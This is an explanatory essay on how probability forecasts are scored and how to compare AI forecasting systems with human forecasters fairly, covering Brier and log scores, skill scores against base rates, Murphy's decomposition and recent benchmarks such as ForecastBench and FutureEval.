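# Comparing the forecasting accuracy and calibration of AI systems and people when they answered different questions

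## How probability forecasts are scored and what is claimed for AI

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that a candidate wins a seat. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Over many forecasts, a scoring rule can measure how close the stated probabilities came to what happened. Researchers now use such rules to compare human forecasters with AI systems, mostly ones built on large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The comparison is fairly simple when both have answered the same questions, but often they have answered different ones.

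The company Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.086 on 16 races, based on their forecasts as they stood the day before the election. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 on 64 live prediction-market questions in August 2025. The AIA Forecaster is an AI system that runs its own searches and reconciles the answers of several AI agents. Because the two scores come from different questions, the superforecasters' lower score doesn't by itself show that they are better forecasters.

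The two scores don't show whether the people or the AI system forecast better, partly because the Senate score depends on a race that was still undecided. Good Judgment published it before Alaska had finished counting, and assumed that Mary Peltola would win there. If Dan Sullivan holds the seat instead, the same 16 forecasts score 0.108, which is worse than the AI system's score, though the forecasters' skill would be the same. The scores also come from entirely different questions. The people forecast elections a day away, after months of polling, while the AI system answered a mixture of questions available on the markets that August. So although Polymarket, a prediction market, scored 0.101 on the Senate races, almost exactly the AI system's score, this doesn't show how the two compare.

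### The Brier score

A question settles (or "resolves", as forecasting platforms say) when it receives its official answer. For a yes/no question, let f be the forecast probability of Yes, and let o be 1 if the question settles Yes and 0 if it settles No. The Brier score is (f − o)², and the headline figure is its average over the question set.

A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the question settles Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it settles No, which is sixteen times as bad. If the forecaster says 80% on many questions and 80% of them settle Yes, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

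Average scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone can get 0.25 without knowing anything. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds suggest in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that readers take the square root to interpret values in between. The square root of 0.086 is about 0.29, so a score of 0.086 is what a forecaster would get by putting 71% on everything that happens and 29% on everything that does not.

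The definition also explains why the average score changes so much with the Alaska outcome. Changing one outcome from Yes to No changes that question's score from (1 − f)² to f², a difference of 2f − 1. The average over 16 races changes by 0.022, so the score for Alaska changes by about 0.35, and the superforecasters must have given Peltola roughly a 68% chance. Even with such an unremarkable forecast, changing that one outcome was enough to reverse the order of the two headline figures.

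Squaring the error avoids a flaw in simply averaging the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards false certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the flaw with a fair die and the question "Will I roll a 6?". If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80 and 0% scores higher still.

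The Brier score has no such flaw. Let p be the probability the forecaster actually holds, and f the one they report. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (f − p)² depends on the reported forecast f, and it is smallest, at zero, when f = p. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

The algebra has a second consequence, which matters more for comparisons between people and machines. Even an honest forecaster's expected score includes the term p(1 − p). If p is also the true chance of the event, nobody can expect a better score than p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance. Two forecasters who both know the exact odds can therefore get very different scores if one forecasts coin tosses and the other forecasts events with a 95% chance.

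Transforming a proper score can easily make it improper. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs one of the main AI forecasting tests, now reports a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question the index reduces to the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, a rule that rewards false certainty, and the institute agreed that the description was wrong. The index and the Brier score rank forecasters in the same order.

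### The logarithmic score

Metaculus builds all its scores on a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A higher logarithmic score is better, and the maximum is 0, for giving that outcome a probability of 100%.

| Forecast of Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
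|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out wrong loses another 0.018 on the Brier score, which barely changes an average, but another 2.3 on the log score. A wrong forecast of 100% gets a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes/no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A forecaster with one extremely overconfident miss can easily rank ahead of another on the Brier score and behind on the log score.

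Metaculus rarely publishes the raw logarithm. Its Baseline score rescales the logarithm so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, while 90% scores +85 or −232. Someone who believes the probability is 80% should therefore expect 28 points from forecasting 80% and about 22 from exaggerating to 90%. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so it depends on who else took part. With only two parties, it is a head-to-head score. If AI systems forecast 60%, people forecast 66% and the answer is Yes, the AI side scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5.

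### The forecasters

"AI" refers to quite different things in these comparisons. The simplest is a single language model that is given a question and returns a probability, without news or tools. Most of the strong results come from larger systems, in which a program (a "scaffold" or "harness") runs one or more models through a research process. Cassi AI's system, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. An ensemble of models then makes forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final number. The writer Scott Alexander tried a commercial system of this type for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and came with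 212 sources.

The human forecasters vary just as much. The members of the public surveyed for these comparisons have little or no forecasting experience, while superforecasters have earned their title in tournaments. Metaculus selects its experts, called Pros, for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

The human forecast in a comparison is often a crowd median or a market price rather than one person's forecast. A crowd median is the middle value of many people's forecasts, and it usually beats most of the individuals in it because it is less noisy and less biased. Metaculus publishes one, weighted towards recent forecasts, as its Community Prediction. A market price also implies a probability. If a contract pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 43 cents, the implied probability is about 43%. "AI beats humans" can therefore mean that an elaborate system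 beat the median of a survey, or that a bare model beat a team of experts, and these would be very different achievements.

### The two main live test beds

In a live test, forecasters predict events that have not happened yet, so no human or AI can have seen the answers. Most of the evidence on how AI compares with top human forecasters comes from two such tests.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark of the same name, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. A new round opens every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the current version, in which each round has 250 market questions, taken from forecasting platforms ("Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"), and 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as inflation rates or counts of riots.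 The two halves carry equal weight. A Baseline leaderboard ranks models without any aids, and a Tournament leaderboard admits any system. The superforecasters in the ranking answered one round, in July 2024, and most of the AI systems answered later ones, so the leaderboard uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Even so, the superforecasters' published score rose from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 some months later, though their forecasts had not changed. Presumably more of the questions had settled, which changed the difficulty estimates.

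Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting systems (bots). Pros answer some of the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from January to April 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions and ten Pros forecast on 99 of them. The questions included yes/no, numeric and multiple-choice ones. Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the Pros' answers. For the main comparison, Metaculus merges the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer.

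### The dispute in late 2026

In July 2026 Alexander judged the best people and the best bots "too close to clearly tell apart", with the bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. By November he had gone further. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. He cited ForecastBench, whose operators had announced likely parity in July, and the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that both people and bots enter. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considered AI agents close to top human performance.

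Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, objecting that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a single round of human forecasts from 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone, on questions unlike those that decision-makers ask. Metaculus's position is somewhere between the two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its Pros were still ahead of the bots in the latest season, but by a margin that chance could easily produce.

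Some of these people have a stake in the answer. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. But most of the disagreement is about inference and would remain even if nobody had a stake. Both camps accept that the published scores are close, but they disagree about whether close scores on these questions, against these particular people, show equal skill.

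### Why weather services are the model

Meteorologists had argued over how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier was worried about forecasters who "hedged" by choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. Under the new rule, he wrote, a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". The Bureau tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier reported that some of the early complaints came from disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

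Weather services have scored probability forecasts ever since, and the list of verification methods kept by the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* includes methods for probability of precipitation. These services had to deal with the problem of forecasters answering different questions. A forecaster in a desert and one on a wet coast face different weather, so a service that wants to know which is better has to allow for the climate.

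Brier's own example used ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the scale ran from 0 to 2, and the score in today's form is 0.095. That falls between the superforecasters' Senate score and the AI system's market score, but the three cannot be ranked this way because the questions were different. Brier made a more useful comparison, with a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so such a forecaster, saying 30% every time, would have scored 0.21 on today's scale.

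## Check the base rate and measure skill against a reference forecast

The score of 0.21 for Brier's imaginary forecaster follows from a general rule. Let b be the base rate, the share of questions in a set that settle Yes, and suppose someone forecasts b on every question. A share b of the questions then score (1 − b)² each and the rest score b² each, so the average is

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

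No other constant forecast does better, because saying f every time scores (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

| Share of questions that settle Yes | Score for forecasting that share every time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The scores are symmetrical, so a set with 90% Yes gives the same 0.09 as a set with 10%. Someone who cannot tell the questions apart and forecasts the base rate for all of them may score 0.25 or 0.01, depending on the set. They would seem well ahead of the superforecasters, who scored 0.086 on the Senate races, if they answered a set in which 5% of questions settle Yes.

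Accounting for the base rate can reverse a comparison. Suppose an AI system scores 0.085 on questions of which 10% resolved Yes, and a person scores 0.15 on questions of which 50% did. The AI system's error is much lower, but always forecasting 10% would have scored 0.09 on its questions, so it improved on that by only 0.005, or about 6%. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25 on the person's questions, so the person improved on that by 0.10, or 40%.

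These percentages are skill scores. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative skill. In the example, the AI system has a skill of 0.06 and the person 0.40. This removes the AI system's apparent lead, but it doesn't prove that the person is the better forecaster, since the person's questions may have been easier for some other reason.

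The essay *Can you cheat the Brier score?* shows how easily a platform could exploit the effect. Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus had said on a podcast that the platform's forecasts scored 0.072 on about 80 questions. The essay suggests that a rival could beat that by copying the questions and making the answers more certain, for instance by asking whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2020 instead of before 2030. The rival's forecasters would get lower scores without being any better. Aguirre compared the 0.072 with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and 0.33, the score for guessing probabilities at random. The base rate would have been more informative, because 0.072 is a skill of 0.71 if half the questions settled Yes and 0.20 if a tenth did.

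### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters learned this lesson in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. From March to May, usually twice a day, he forecast whether conditions in each district favoured tornadoes. His pooled results for the three months were as follows.

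| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. He traced the "serious fallacy" to the assumption that forecasting a tornado and forecasting its absence were equally difficult, even though tornadoes were rare.

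But Finley's forecasts did have some value. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his all-clears, and always forecasting "no tornado" could not have produced that difference. Gilbert therefore tried to measure how much better Finley had done than chance. With 51 tornadoes on 2,803 occasions, 100 warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 of them. Gilbert subtracted that number from Finley's 28 hits and from the 123 occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, then divided the first result by the second to get 0.22. People already disagreed about how to measure skill. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the share of quiet occasions with a false warning, 2.6%, from the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of, 55%, which gives 0.52.

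The Brier score can also be computed from the same table. If Finley's forecasts count as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his score is the share he got wrong, 0.034. Always forecasting the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.018, so Finley's skill is −0.90. If he had instead said 28% whenever he expected a tornado and 0.9% whenever he did not, he would have scored 0.015, a skill of 0.14. The two skill figures differ only because they attach different probabilities to the same yes-or-no forecasts.

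### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The meteorologist Murphy had earlier separated these two aspects of a forecast in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which divides the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

To derive the split, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group k contains n of the N questions, the forecaster said f on all of them, and a share o of them settled Yes. By the algebra used above for a constant forecast, the average score within the group is

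(f − o)² + o(1 − o).

Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the questions, n/N. The average of (f − o)² is the reliability term. The average of o(1 − o) needs one more step. The average of o is the base rate b, and the average of o² is b² plus the average of (o − b)². So the average of o(1 − o) is b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². Putting the pieces together,

Brier = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

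= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability term is confusingly named, because lower is better. It is zero when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Resolution, for which higher is better, is zero when the questions in every group settle Yes equally often. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate.

Take a forecaster who answers 100 questions, of which half settle Yes.

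| Forecast | Questions | Settled Yes | (f − o)² | (o − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10, or 20% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 50 | 40, or 80% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.18. Scoring the questions directly gives the same answer, since the 20% forecasts score 0.16 on average and the 60% forecasts score 0.20.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term in the decomposition is a difference between ordinary Brier scores, which makes the terms easier to interpret. The forecaster scored 0.18, but would have scored 0.16 if each stated probability had been replaced with the frequency observed in its group, so that 60% became 80%. The reliability term is the difference between those scores, 0.02. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and the resolution term is the difference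 between 0.25 and 0.16, which is 0.09. The skill score is (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty, which here is 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 0.28.

For Finley, the reliability term is 0.0186, the resolution term is 0.0025 and the uncertainty term is 0.0179. His false certainty worsened his score more than seven times as much as distinguishing dangerous days from quiet ones improved it.

The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies the split to AI models on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes, so the term is 0.25 for every model and cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. It does not cancel when two forecasters have answered different sets of questions. In the earlier example, uncertainty was 0.09 for the AI system and 0.25 for the person, a gap of 0.16 that came from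 the questions and not from their forecasts.

The other two terms are hard to estimate from a small sample. When forecasters use many different probabilities, each probability applies to only a question or two, so analysts combine neighbouring forecasts into bins, such as everything from 60% to 70%. The terms then add up only approximately, and their values depend on the method. Siegert sorts 27 years of forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last into five bins. All eight summers in the top bin turned out warmer, so the corrected forecast for that bin is 100%, based on only eight cases. The reliability term is 0.022 with bins, but 0.010 when Siegert fits a smooth curve to the same forecasts. Putting each forecast in its own bin would make the problem worse, because the "corrected" forecasts would then simply be the outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution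 of probability forecasts* explains that a split calculated from a sample overstates how much such corrections could improve the score.

### Which reference forecast to use

The constant base-rate forecast is only one possible reference. Murphy (1992) writes in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that meteorologists usually choose between climatology, which is the long-run frequency of an event, and persistence, which is the forecast that present conditions will continue.

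The long-run frequency is a good reference forecast for events that recur often under stable conditions, like rain at one weather station. If there is a trend or a season, the long-run frequency is easy to beat, and the forecaster gets credit for noticing an obvious pattern. Siegert gives the example of forecasts of average European summer temperatures, scored with an extension of the Brier score to quantities, where lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.138, the long-run record 0.215, and a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature 0.179. The forecasts' skill is therefore 0.36 against the long-run record but only 0.23 against the forecast based on the previous summer, because European summers had been getting warmer.

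For political and economic questions, persistence means predicting that the status quo will continue, for example that a minister will stay in office, a ceasefire will hold, or a central bank will leave its rate unchanged. Many questions are about whether something will change by a deadline, and a forecaster can do well on them by mostly answering no. A fair version of this reference forecast could give the status quo whatever probability past cases suggest. It shouldn't give 100%, because the Brier score penalty would be large each time something did change.

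A category base rate uses a separate frequency for each kind of question. It is a more demanding reference than a single overall rate, but the evaluator has to choose the categories. The 2026 Alaska Senate race could be grouped with Senate races, races in Alaska, or races with close polls, and each group may have a different base rate. The evaluator should fix the categories before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose ones that make a forecaster look good or bad.

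An expert crowd is the hardest of these references to beat, and a skill score means little unless its reference is named. Zero skill against the base rate means a forecaster did no better than predicting the base rate for every question, while zero skill against a panel of superforecasters means the forecaster matched the panel. A market price can also serve as the reference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the best AI system in an earlier test scored 0.109, worse than the 0.096 scored by the market price alone, even though the system had been given that price.

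A forecaster's measured skill depends on the choice of reference, even among references that require no knowledge. Guessing probabilities at random between 0 and 1 gives a Brier score of about 0.33, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes. Someone who scores 0.28 on a set where half the questions resolve Yes has a skill of 0.16 against random guessing and −0.12 against always saying 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, conclude that there is no single absolute benchmark for skill in probability forecasts. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best possible unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is a constant probability.

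### How pooling categories creates false skill

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. Each day's highest temperature is a random draw, from a warmer distribution on one island than on the other. No one can do better than forecast each island's usual weather, so a sensible measure should show no skill.

Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each pair of island climates and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. When they pooled the islands and used the overall frequency as the reference, the Brier skill score was positive. The score rose as they made the climates more different, although the forecasts contained no more information about the next day.

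The same happens with a mixture of forecasting questions. Suppose there are two categories of 100 questions each, and 10% of the questions settle Yes in the first and 90% in the second. A forecaster who knows only these two rates gives 10% for every question in the first category and 90% for every question in the second, and scores 0.09. Half of all 200 questions settle Yes, so a reference forecast of 50% for every question scores 0.25, and the forecaster's skill against it is 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64. If the reference forecast is each category's own rate, it also scores 0.09, and the forecaster's skill is zero.

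Pooling also hides differences between forecasters. If a second forecaster scores 0.06 on these 200 questions, the pooled skill is 0.64 for the first forecaster and 0.76 for the second, so both look good and the second looks only slightly better. Measured against the category rates, the first forecaster's skill is 0 and the second's is 0.33.

Pooling places with different base rates can raise a skill score substantially in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at points across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, the modern name for Gilbert's 1884 ratio. Pooling the whole country gave about 0.415. When they sorted the points into six groups by how often it rained that much and averaged the groups' scores, they got about 0.28. In 1888, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had already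 objected that correcting Finley's mixed percentages for chance, as Gilbert had, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

Hamill and Juras describe two ways to calculate a Brier skill score that accounts for categories with different base rates. An evaluator can use each category's own rate as the reference forecast and compare the two overall scores, or can calculate a skill score within each category and average those. Both would give zero for the islands, but they can give very different results elsewhere. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions with 50% Yes and 100 with 2% Yes. On the first set, the forecaster scores 0.15 and the category rate scores 0.25, a skill of 0.40. On the second, the forecaster scores 0.0294 and the category rate scores 0.0196, a skill of −0.50. Comparing the overall scores gives a skill of 0.33, because nearly all the reference error comes from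 the 50% questions. Averaging the two skills gives −0.05. The average weights the categories equally, but it is very sensitive to the rare events, where the reference error is so small that a couple of surprises can change the result substantially.

They also recommend an easy check before reporting anyone's skill, which is to score a forecaster who knows only the category rates and make sure the method gives that forecaster zero skill.

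### When "Yes" has no common meaning

In a mixed question set, the base rate depends partly on wording. Suppose 100 questions ask whether a government will fall within a year, and ten governments fall. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 and has no skill, because 10% is the base rate. Now suppose an editor rewords half of the questions to ask whether the government will survive, with five of the ten falls in each half. A forecaster with the same beliefs says 10% on one half and 90% on the other and still scores 0.09. But 50 of the 100 questions now resolve Yes, so a reference forecast of the pooled base rate, 50%, scores 0.25, and the forecaster's skill rises from 0 to 0.64 only because the wording changed.

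Murphy's split has the same problem because its three terms all depend on which answer counts as Yes. This doesn't matter when every question asks about rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out to adapt the split to a US intelligence tournament on geopolitics, which asked about elections, epidemics, stock indices and wars. The questions had between two and five possible answers and were open for anywhere from less than a week to months. Competitors updated their forecasts daily.

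As a remedy, they weight the forecasts so that every question counts equally. If a question is open for 100 days, each day's forecast gets a hundredth of that question's weight. Each bin in Murphy's split then uses the total weight of its forecasts instead of their number. To deal with the arbitrary labels, they shuffle the order of the answers within each question, calculate the split, repeat this many times and average the results. Shuffling leaves the Brier score unchanged, but the terms of the split no longer depend on whether the question's author asked about survival or collapse.

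Merkle and Hartman applied the method to four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions. The systems' scores are on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

| System | Resolution | Reliability term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.349 |

System 1 was the best at separating what would happen from what would not, but it came last because its probabilities were the worst calibrated. The overall score alone doesn't show this, and it matters to anyone trying to improve the system because poor calibration is often easier to correct than missing knowledge.

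Randomly shuffling which answer counts as "yes" is of little help when forecasters have answered different questions, because Merkle and Hartman require every system to have answered the same ones. On yes/no questions, shuffling also means the base rate tends towards 50%, whatever the original wording. The uncertainty term of the Brier score is then about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale for both coin tosses and near-certainties, so it can no longer show that one set of questions was more lopsided than another. To compare across sets, an evaluator still needs category rates, with questions worded in a consistent direction.

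### Faults in the skill score itself

Evaluators often calculate the base rate from the questions they are scoring. H. H. Clayton objected to this in 1889 and argued that the frequencies should come from an earlier period. Nobody knew in advance that 30% would be the best constant forecast for Brier's ten occasions. A rate fitted afterwards scores b(1 − b)(1 − 1/n) on average, where b is the true rate and n is the number of questions. For ten fair coin tosses, the reference therefore averages 0.225, so a forecaster who says 50% every time and scores 0.25 appears to have negative skill.

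The error shrinks as the set grows, but it grows again when the set is divided into categories. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five AI models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Of these, 40% settled Yes, so the pooled reference scored 0.240. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, a skill of 0.057, and was the only model with positive skill. Nel also gives the Yes rate for each of the main categories, such as sports and economics. Forecasting those rates would have scored about 0.224, so Claude seems to have no skill against that reference.

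That conclusion is too hasty, because several of the 13 categories have fewer than ten questions and one has only one. Hamill and Juras suggest cross-validation, which here means estimating the rate for each question from the other questions in its category. With this method, and with the overall rate used for the single-question category, the category reference scores about 0.246 and Claude's skill is about 0.08. The category rates do slightly worse than one overall rate would, so 300 questions are too few to estimate 13 rates well. An evaluator could merge the small categories or, better, estimate the rates from Kalshi's many older questions.

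Nel's other four models had skills between −0.41 and −0.80. A skill as low as −0.80 is always a reason to check the raw forecasts, and these figures probably reflect a misunderstanding of the prompt as well as poor forecasting. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, yet 65% of its answers were right. If it had rated Yes the likelier outcome almost every time, only about 40% of its answers would have been right. It probably often answered No and then gave its confidence in No, which the scoring treated as a high probability of Yes.

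Small samples cause another problem when events are rare. If 20 independent questions each have a 5% chance of settling Yes, there is a 36% chance that none of them does. The fitted reference would then score exactly zero, and calculating the skill score would mean dividing by zero. If just one question settles Yes, the skill score can be calculated, but that one outcome determines nearly all of the result.

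Finally, the skill score isn't strictly proper when the reference depends on the outcomes, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain. A forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose that nine of ten questions have settled, one of them Yes, and that a forecaster thinks the last has a 50% chance. If it settles Yes, the base rate will be 20% and the reference will score 0.16. If it settles No, the base rate will be 10% and the reference will score 0.09. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies errors, so the forecaster should worry more about being wrong if the answer is No. The report f that gives the best expected skill minimises

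0.5(1 − f)² ÷ 0.16 + 0.5f² ÷ 0.09,

and the answer is 36%, well below the forecaster's real belief. The incentive fades in larger sets. If 99 questions had settled, ten of them Yes, the best report would be 48%. It disappears altogether if the evaluator takes the base rate from earlier data, because the reference score is then a fixed number.

### Language models against the base rate on Polymarket

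Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 yes/no questions from more than 600,000 settled Polymarket markets. The sample covers nine categories, including sports, politics, crypto and weather. They gave six language models only the question and asked for a probability. About half the questions had settled by the end of 2024, so the models might have learned the answers in training. The rest settled on or after 30 June 2025, and the main results concern these later questions. The reference forecast gives each of them the same probability, equal to the share that settled Yes. Its Brier score was about 0.216, which corresponds to a base rate of roughly 32% or 68%.

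| Model | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 |

The Claude models' error was between 11% and 15% lower than the error from always forecasting the base rate. The larger of the two Qwen models, which are made by Alibaba, could not be distinguished from the base rate, and the smaller did worse. Without this comparison, a score of 0.183 might look respectable, because it is well below the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

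Murphy's split, which Li and colleagues report for the Opus forecasts, shows that the Brier score improved between the two periods even though skill fell slightly. The score went from 0.207 on the earlier questions to 0.193 on the later ones, whose answers Opus could not have seen. Uncertainty fell by more than that, from 0.233 to 0.215, because the later outcomes were more lopsided. Opus's probabilities were also better calibrated, and the reliability term improved from 0.023 to 0.012. But Opus became a little worse at telling questions apart, and resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. As a share of the reference error, skill fell from about 0.11 to 0.10.

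The scores varied much more between categories than between the Claude models. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a gap of 0.103, while the largest difference between two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009. Li and colleagues conclude that the category matters far more than the model. The raw scores are a good reason not to compare an AI system tested on weather with one tested on sports. They don't show that the models understand geopolitics better than sports, because the Yes rates may differ between the categories and Li and colleagues do not report them. Because the reference forecast is one pooled rate for all nine categories, some of the Claude models' measured skill could also come from differences in those Yes rates, as Hamill and Juras found with their islands.

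Base rates can't explain every difference, though. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The outcomes were identical, so the gap must come from the forecasts, although with so few questions a handful of bad misses could account for it.

The study is weak evidence about the best AI forecasters of late 2026. The newest of its six models date from early 2026, and none of the six could search for news. When asked about a football match, a model may lack information about who is injured, or even who still plays for the team. The date boundary also may not have kept every answer out of the training data. Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, so they may include the answers to some of the later questions, though Sonnet 4.6 did no better on those questions than Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues also did not compare the models with market prices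 or expert forecasters, so we can't tell whether a skill of 0.15 is most of what was achievable on these questions or only a small part of it.

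## Check how hard the questions were and how far ahead they were asked

How much skill anyone can achieve on a set of questions depends on how predictable the events are. Let q be the true chance that a question settles Yes, and let f be the forecast. By the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the difficulty of the question. It is greatest when q is 0.5, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (f − q)² is the forecaster's error. People comparing forecasters want to know the error, but the Brier score gives only the sum of the two terms.

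Two question sets can have the same base rate but very different difficulty. Suppose half the questions in an easy set have a 5% chance of settling Yes and the other half have a 95% chance, while in a hard set the chances are 30% and 70%. About half the questions in each set will settle Yes.

| Question set | Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Knows every chance exactly | 0.0475 | 0.81 |
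| Easy | Off by 15 points | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Hard | Knows every chance exactly | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Hard | Off by 15 points | 0.2325 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who says 20% when the right probability is 5%, and 80% when it is 95%, is off by 15 points on every question in the easy set. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is still a third of the score of someone who gives exactly the right probabilities on the hard set. Measuring skill against the base rate doesn't fix this, because the base rate is 50% on both sets and always saying 50% scores 0.25 on each.

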